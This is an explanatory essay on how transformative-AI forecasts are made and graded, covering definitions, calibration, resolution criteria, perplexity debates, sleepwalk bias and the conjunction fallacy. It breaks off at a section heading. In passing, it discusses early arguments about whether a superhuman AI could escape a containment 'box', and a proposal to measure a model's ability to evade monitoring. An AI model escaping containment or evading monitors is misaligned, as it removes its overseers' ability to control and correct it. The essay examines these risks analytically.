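# Why simple stories about transformative AI may fail to predict what happens

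## What is forecast about transformative AI, and in what form

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, a change that writers on the subject usually compare with the industrial revolution. Researchers, companies, governments and amateur forecasters have published many forecasts of when it will arrive and what it will do. Some give a single year, while others give a trend line extended into the future, a probability, or a month-by-month story. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, observe that optimistic forecasts draw money and talent into the field and so may speed up the development they describe. How much trust a forecast deserves depends on its subject and its form, since a year, a probability and a story go wrong in different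 ways.

### The terms

The usual definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do, without human help, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the price of human labour. Or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main cause of the transition.

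This definition is based on a system's effects, while related terms are based on its abilities, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out. A system that could only read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enough to count as transformative, even if it were useless at most other human work. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. In a later series of essays, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky concentrated on one route to transformative AI, through systems that can automate essentially all the human activities that advance science and technology.

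Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. There is no settled view of how wide the range must be or which humans to compare the machine with. Sarma and colleagues list several definitions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, means systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey of researchers, asked about machines that could match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built a test battery covering ten domains from the psychology of human cognition. OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored 27% on it and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI. Bostrom, a philosopher, uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains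 of interest.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, or in which its economic effects speed up sharply. Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that "slow" case means growth of about 19% a year, compared with a few per cent a year over the past two centuries. If a developer kept a rapidly improving system inside its own laboratory, takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition without affecting economic statistics.

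### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues separate three targets that forecasters often treat as one. Capability exists once some system can do a given task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability in widespread products or in their daily work. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states become large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

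Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. AI may take less time, because software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and sufficiently capable systems might help to deploy themselves. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power, so ChatGPT's rapid growth is little evidence of how quickly businesses will reorganize around AI.

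In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, forecasts depended heavily on which outcome the question described. The median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of this 69-year gap makes sense, since machines have to be deployed before they can replace workers. Deployment probably doesn't explain all of it, however, and Sarma and colleagues attribute part of it to the wording of the questions.

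### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecasts give a date. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. A date alone doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. Karnofsky instead gave probabilities for several dates, estimating a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. That leaves about a one-third chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

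Some forecasts extend a trend in past measurements. The evaluation group METR measures how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes on its own half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months. METR put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. At the same pace, three more doublings would bring it to a forty-hour working week by about autumn 2027. This forecast depends on the assumption that the doublings continue.

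Other forecasters give probabilities for precise questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts such questions to a panel of 339 experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set up the panel because public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts that anyone could prove wrong. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

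A qualitative prediction describes what kind of thing will happen, or in what order, without giving a number. For example, Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff includes the prediction that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and then dramatically. Someone who accepts this expects warning signs before the dramatic speedup, whatever year it happens.

The remaining two forms, narrative forecasts and planning scenarios, are stories. A narrative forecast is detailed and dated, and its author offers it as a best guess. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Planners use a planning scenario to test decisions, without claiming that it is the most likely future. In RAND's 2024 "Day After AGI" exercises, participants had to recommend policies for a world in which AGI was at hand, and their advice varied dramatically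 with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Defence planners similarly prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### What it means for a forecast to be reliable

Forecasters' probabilities are reliable, or well calibrated, if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one event that had a 70% chance and didn't happen doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake.

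The Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades the answers themselves. Write each probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose three people answer three invented questions about the coming year:

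| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new model pass a certain exam? | Yes | 80% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Will parliament adopt a certain AI law? | No | 60% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Will a certain chip halve in price? | No | 10% | 0% | 33.3% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.137** | **0.333** | **0.222** |

Ana's score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 3. Ben was exactly right twice but comes last, because squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Cleo is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the events happened, but her forecasts didn't indicate which ones would, and Ana's rougher forecasts scored better. With only three questions, luck could explain all of these differences, and a serious comparison needs many more.

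Forecasting only works if people can agree on the outcome, so forecasters write resolution criteria, rules that fix in advance what will count as a yes. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), explains how much these rules can affect a forecast. On the Millennium Prize question, he noted that the words "substantially assist" are subjective, and then considered the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize. The institute recognises a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland accordingly gave a probability of 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030, compared with the median expert's 20.4% for 2030.

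On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that two bodies that maintain the checking software and its library endorsed it the day after the announcement. Even if a journal had published the proof immediately, the Clay institute could not recognise it before November 2028. The 2027 question is therefore on course to resolve as "no", which would give Mayland's 2% forecast an almost perfect score of 0.0004, although Alpöge and Claude had their proof more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question now depends largely on journals and committees. The institute's decision on the Poincaré conjecture,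 the only one of the seven with a recognised solution when Mayland spoke, came seven years after publication. The exact wording made the question gradable, but it also made the question measure something somewhat different from what most readers would want to know.

The wording of reports about forecasts can also mislead. In one report, the expert panel's "probability" of rapid AI progress was actually the panelists' average estimate, 23%, of the share of their own panel that would later say events most resembled the rapid scenario. A critique on the page of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report.

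Trend lines allow a different check, which is whether later measurements fall on the line. In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year, this time at 80% success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert answer as 3.4 hours, up from a starting value of 1.5. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. So the experts were right to expect a steep climb, but had allowed the whole year for something that mostly happened within weeks. And a line can hold without settling the larger question. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differs from Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, in large part over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict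 2025 AI progress?*

Qualitative predictions and stories can only be tested more loosely. Christiano's ordering would be wrong if AI research suddenly ran many times faster with no modest speed-up beforehand, but people could argue for years about what counts as "modest". Readers can test a narrative forecast by checking how many of its separate claims came true, in what order, and whether for the reasons given in the forecast, without expecting every detail to be right. A planning scenario may never happen and still be useful, if the people who rehearsed it went on to make better decisions.

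### Why nobody can grade the main forecast yet

Forecasters can build track records on short-term questions, some of which resolve every month. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecasts of AGI itself have resolved, and that a good record on next year's benchmark scores need not carry over to a vague and unprecedented event decades away. Even announcements that AGI has arrived have not settled whether it has. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Test results did not settle the question either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with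 software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, attributes the dispute over whether AGI has arrived to incompatible definitions. In its account, OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by efficiency of learning, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by the acceleration of science. The article then infers that AGI cannot have arrived, since otherwise the dispute would have ended. That does not follow, because people with four different definitions would go on arguing whatever the machines could do.

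Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and confirmation would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), the two companies replaced this condition in April 2026 with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models.

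Forecasting platforms have had to write their own definitions. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, the median forecast during 2026 was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the weaker standard includes exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one begins with a two-hour adversarial conversation in text, images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance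 of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Because the two groups were answering different questions, the twenty-year gap between this date and Metaculus's 2030 does not measure how much they disagree.

Forecasts of transformative AI are even harder to grade, because the term is defined by a change in civilisation. Historians could confidently recognise such a change only once it was well under way, and by then grading the forecasts would be too late to help anyone prepare.

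Until then, the evidence about these forecasts is indirect, and it bears on three questions. First, how much accuracy is lost because any story about AI follows a few variables and holds the rest of the world fixed? Second, can a forecaster say anything about things that may exist in the future but that nobody yet has a concept for, or at least leave room for them? Third, what can scenarios do for people who have to make decisions now, if the events in them never happen?

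## What a simple story about AI leaves out

A simplified narrative describes the future using a few variables and leaves everything else unchanged or unmentioned. One example is the claim that AI will soon write all software and that programmers will therefore lose their jobs. The only variable here is AI's ability to write code. The conclusion may still be right, but it depends on an assumption, which the person making the claim may not have noticed, that people will want no more software than before once it costs almost nothing.

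Oversimplifying a story about AI is a different fault from making it vague. A simplified story usually makes claims specific enough to turn out wrong. If someone says only that AI will change everything, no outcome could count against the claim.

Like simple stories, deliberately simplified models follow only a few variables, but their builders state which ones and what they assume. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each AI system's results on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calls its projection of the index's trend a "naive forecast", so readers know that it assumes the trend will continue unchanged. If a newspaper repeats the projected number without that assumption, it turns the model into a simple story.

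### One variable changes and the others stay fixed

The usual mistake is to predict how one variable will change, then work out the consequences in a world that otherwise resembles the present one. The prediction about the variable may be correct, but the change gives people reasons to behave differently, and their new behaviour alters the consequences.

In symbols, let *y* be the outcome, *x* the variable that the forecaster follows, and *z* something that the forecaster leaves out. The full effect of *x* on *y* is

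d*y*/d*x* = ∂*y*/∂*x* + (∂*y*/∂*z*)(d*z*/d*x*)

The first term is the direct effect of *x* with *z* held fixed, and a simplified narrative includes only this term. The second term is the effect of *z* on the outcome multiplied by the response of *z* to *x*. It can be as large as the first and have the opposite sign.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town are ill in an epidemic and the number doubles every week. The simple projection is that 32,000 will be ill after five weeks. But after three weeks, when 8,000 are ill, everyone sees the crowded hospitals and halves their contacts, which stops the growth. After five weeks the number ill is still 8,000, a quarter of the projection. A forecaster who relied on the simple projection would expect this town to have four times as many people ill as one whose government ordered the same cut in contacts, but the numbers would be the same.

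The researcher Lukas Gloor made a milder version of this mistake during the Covid pandemic, as he explains in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*. He overestimated the difference between countries with and without lockdowns because he had not allowed for people choosing to stay at home. Lockdowns saved fewer lives than he had expected, but they also cost less, since people would have avoided shops and restaurants anyway. Gloor calls such forecasts "incongruent" because they describe a world whose parts do not fit together, such as one where hospitals overflow and everyone knows somebody with the virus, yet people go on eating out as normal.

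Gloor found two more incongruent forecasts in discussions of AI. Many people who worried about AI were unprepared for the public reaction to ChatGPT, which showed people who had paid no attention to the field how fast it was moving. It then became much easier to ask for strong policies to reduce AI risk. Early writers on AI risk debated whether a superhuman system could escape from a "box", a computer with no internet connection. They assumed that profit-seeking companies would keep a useful product locked away. Instead, companies connected gradually improving systems to the internet for profit, long before any system was superhuman in all areas, and releasing new models became the default.

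Gloor concedes that hindsight may make these mistakes look more avoidable than they were. People who expected AI to advance in sudden jumps had little reason to imagine a moderately capable chatbot years before anything transformative. He thinks the public reaction became foreseeable as a possibility sometime between OpenAI's models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a comment on the post, Kaj Sotala said he had foreseen that companies would release AI systems by default. He had argued in 2015, in work with Roman Yampolskiy, and again in a 2018 book, that financial incentives would lead companies to deploy increasingly sophisticated systems, making boxing largely irrelevant.

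### Expecting people to sleepwalk

Predictions of disaster often assume that nobody will do much to prevent it. Stefan Schubert (2016) named this tendency sleepwalk bias in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Schubert suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it, and because forecasters mix up predictions, meaning what they would bet on, with warnings, meaning what will happen unless somebody acts.

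A list of averted disasters cannot show how common the bias is, because one could also list disasters that nobody averted. Readers of Schubert's essay cited the First World War, which diplomats had more than a month to prevent, and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than others expect. Testing this would require a representative sample of past warnings, which, as one reader remarked, is hard to assemble.

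Schubert later added conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less urgent to voters than their other concerns. Preventing it may require rivals to cooperate, or the technical problem may be harder than it looked. Several of these conditions plausibly hold for advanced AI. Schubert suggests that the relevant people may not be able to observe the danger from AGI clearly, and companies and states are competing to build AGI. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a reason to doubt stories in which everybody ignores AI until it is too late, but it is weak evidence that the response will be sufficient.

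Of Gloor's three examples, only Covid and ChatGPT fit Schubert's description, because in both, people reacted to a danger more strongly than expected. In the third, the AI in a box, developers were less careful than forecasters had expected. A forecaster who corrected only for sleepwalk bias would have predicted even more caution and made a larger error.

### Intelligence as a single scale

Many stories about AI also measure it on a single scale of intelligence, where machines reach the human level at some date and then surpass it. Real systems are jagged, meaning they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-5, for example, has poor long-term memory.

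Jaggedness can leave the question "when will AGI arrive?" without a single answer. Suppose that AI matches skilled people at programming in 2026, at legal research in 2028, at running a company in 2034 and at plumbing in 2041 (these dates are invented). Each definition of AGI includes a list of tasks, and AGI arrives when AI matches skilled people at all of them. The date is 2028 if the list contains only programming and legal research, 2034 if it also includes running a company, and 2041 if it includes plumbing. If AI improved evenly, the four dates would be close together and the choice of list would hardly matter.

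By 2041 this imaginary AI would have been better than people at programming for up to fifteen years. The first system to meet the broadest definition of AGI would be far beyond human level at most other things, so the distinct period of "roughly human-level" AI in some stories may never occur. Sarma and colleagues add that AI may acquire dangerous abilities, such as in cybersecurity or biological research, before it meets any definition of AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore tie extra safety measures to particular dangerous abilities rather than to general intelligence.

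In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over whether a single number could still measure progress. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI companies to use it, alongside other measures, to set common limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman soon called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people.

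Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it has not seen before. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model practises predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower values are better. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the fall from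 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this one process of prediction.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called the loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it to set limits. The main one is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code through rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has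 a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Anyone who followed only the loss would have missed several years of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster around April 2024, between the two releases. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the turn to reinforcement learning.

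These figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but not against all single scales, since Kaplan's composite score is itself one. Mowshowitz also reports that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the loss may follow overall progress more closely in future than it did between 2023 and 2025. But even an accurate scale may not show which abilities are coming. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Someone could therefore correctly forecast that the loss will reach 0.7 without knowing what a model at that level could do.

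### The order in which machines took over work

People long expected machines to take over manual work first, then office work, and creative work last, if ever. The early record supported this, since machines replaced much farm and factory labour before they could write usable text. Recent AI has not followed that order. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a survey in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and another in which 62% of programmers already used it to help write code. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. The surveys count people who use AI, not jobs it has replaced, so they show only that AI reached many desk tasks before it reached many manual ones.

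People once expected machines to master tasks in order of how clever a person must be to do them. The roboticist Hans Moravec warned in the 1980s that seeing and moving, which come easily to small children, are much harder for computers than chess or intelligence tests. The supply of practice material and the harm mistakes can cause better explain the order in which machines actually learned tasks. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself in simulation. Self-driving cars need some practice on real roads, where developers cannot let them make millions of mistakes. Developers had enormous quantities of text, pictures and computer code to train on, and a bad draft harms nobody.

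The old story also left out how buyers responded to lower prices. A commenter on Gloor's post expected AI art to be clearly worse than the best human art, and perhaps worse than the median, but to cost pennies, so there would be more art everywhere, but it would be worse. The commenter compared AI art to machine-made T-shirts and human art to tailored clothes. If customers will accept lower quality at a much lower price, machines can take over much creative work without equalling a good artist.

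### Normal and abnormal technology

Disagreements about the speed of change often reflect two broader narratives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The AI Futures Project, which wrote an essay replying directly to theirs, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years.

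Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from settings where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal behaviour, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They also distinguish between trying a technology and depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They argue that faster research would not remove these obstacles, because benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, and because much valuable knowledge requires slow experiments on people and institutions.

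The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals may buy new tools slowly, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without institutional approval. The group argues that the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and already use their own latest models. It also rejects self-driving cars as evidence of a fixed limit on how fast AI can advance. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars shows how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and that efficiency could improve.

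Each account adds a factor that a plain trend line leaves out. In one, institutions slow the effects of AI, and in the other, AI speeds them up by helping with AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI development already relies heavily on AI but expect this to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump but replies that continuous change can still be dangerously steep. They mainly disagree about which factor will be stronger.

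Each side has better evidence for the response it emphasises than for dismissing the other. The survey figures show how fast informal use can spread, but not that hospitals or courts will hand over decisions. The AI Futures Project also assumes that superintelligent AI would help companies overcome bureaucratic obstacles, which nobody can yet test. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to acceleration inside AI laboratories. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Sarma and colleagues quote this description but do not measure the speed-up.

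Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over transformative AI are more about the history of technology than about AI. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Strong skeptics reject all long-range technological forecasts, while weak ones make such forecasts but expect slower growth. Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions that science cannot settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead technological predictions should reach, and whether innovation speeds up, holds steady or stalls.

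Fisher and Severini express the third choice as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles new ideas must overcome. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do. They cite research from 2020 suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, which would favour the bottlenecks. But that estimate describes research by people, so it cannot show what happens once AI does a large share of the work.

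People who predict accelerating progress and their critics have both relied too much on a single curve. In the early 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal output into a general law of acceleration and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of such claims, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has reached about 92% and is still rising.

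Fisher and Severini are right that knowing how a language model works does not show how fast factories or courts will change, but they overstate the point when they suggest these questions may never have answers. A machine's proofs can be correct whether or not it "really" understands mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Researchers can also measure how many hours people work with AI and how much faster its developers make progress. These measurements will not settle the whole dispute, but they can show that one side has misjudged a particular response.

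### When leaving things out does no harm

Every forecast leaves out almost everything, so an omission is not in itself a fault. The AI Futures Project defends talk of "smarter" machines by citing a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single definition, and a long thin snake could count as larger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than both. Likewise, the AI Futures Project argues, nobody can rank Mozart against Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good defence of claims about AI that is far beyond people at nearly everything. It does not help to date the arrival of "human-level" AI, because AI's abilities are uneven and the date depends on which of them are counted.

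Simple extrapolation can also predict better than more sophisticated caution. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the world too hard to model and relied on the fact that most things usually do not change very quickly. The growthers were right about the pandemic, although Gloor, who also took exponential growth seriously, was wrong about the effect of lockdowns. Leaving behaviour out of a forecast caused little error in the early weeks, when few people outside China had changed theirs, but it caused large errors over the following months.

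A simplification is harmless when the factor it omits does not respond to the predicted change. In the formula above, d*z*/d*x* is then zero and the second term disappears. The term also disappears if the factor responds but does not affect the outcome, or responds only after the forecast period. A forecast of benchmark scores six months ahead can safely leave out school curricula, which will hardly change in that time and will not affect the scores. A forecast of employment in twenty years needs to include them, because students will choose different careers if AI starts to do the work they had planned to train for.

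Whether a number passes this test depends on how it is used. Nobody had a reason to distort perplexity while OpenAI used it only for its own research, but companies would have one if a limit were based on it. Kaplan's other two objections describe what they might do. A company could adjust its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Or it could shift its effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI departing from human intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

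A forecaster can look for the responses that matter by supposing that the prediction has come true and asking who would then have a reason to act differently. Gloor recommends this kind of check, and guesses that people would notice more of these responses by writing out a detailed scenario than by reasoning only about growth rates.

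## Why detail makes a scenario convincing but less probable

A detailed scenario can reveal responses that a bare trend line doesn't show, which is why Gloor recommends writing one. But every event the writer adds is one more thing that has to happen, so the scenario becomes less likely to come true. Readers nevertheless tend to find a story with causes, motives and named countries easier to believe than a plain statement of how it ends.

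### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The probability that events A and B both happen cannot be higher than the probability that B happens, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which B happens. This is called the conjunction rule, and it holds even if A would make B much more likely. An invasion may well lead to a war, but "an invasion followed by a war" is still no more probable than "a war", which could also start in other ways.

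For a story with *n* steps, the chance that all of them happen is

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely, yet the story will probably go wrong somewhere. If the steps have a 95% chance each, the whole still has only about a 60% chance.

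The rule applies only when we compare a story with part of itself. "AI research speeds up tenfold by 2030 because of a new training method" cannot be more probable than "AI research speeds up tenfold by 2030". But the longer claim may still be more probable than a short, vague claim that is not part of it, such as "AI development stops by 2030".

### How a cause raises the estimate

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called a breach of this rule the conjunction fallacy. They tested for it in July 1982 by questioning 115 professional forecasters at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations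 in 1983. The other estimated the probability that in 1983 the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. Both groups chose from nine values, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The forecasters rated the two events together more than three times as likely as the break alone. A question about American oil consumption gave a similar result. The average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in 1983 and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

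Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The question about Poland may also have alerted the second group to a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had not considered. If so, the first group's fault was a lack of imagination, and the higher estimate might have been the better one.

That defence does not work for experiments in which the same people saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% said it was more probable that "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" than that "he has had a heart attack". In another experiment, students bet on which sequence of colours would turn up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can never appear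 unless the shorter one does. Even with $25 at stake, 65% of the players chose the longer sequence, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

Adding a motive to a scenario can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation to 171 students, who then ranked what the police might find by likelihood. For half of the students, one item was "killed one of his employees", and 23% of them ranked it above his being a drug addict. For the other half, the item was "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The added words exclude killings from revenge or in self-defence, so they can only lower the probability. Scenarios about AI contain many such motives. For example, a government drops its safety rules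 because it fears that a rival is ahead.

Rephrasing the question can reduce this error. According to *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many biases of this kind disappear when questions concern frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results give this some support. When they asked students what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made the same mistake, and only 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A reader can apply this to forecasts by imagining 100 futures. If AI automates AI research by 2028 in 30 of them, then AI does so and China also steals the resulting model in at most 30.

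### Totals above 100%

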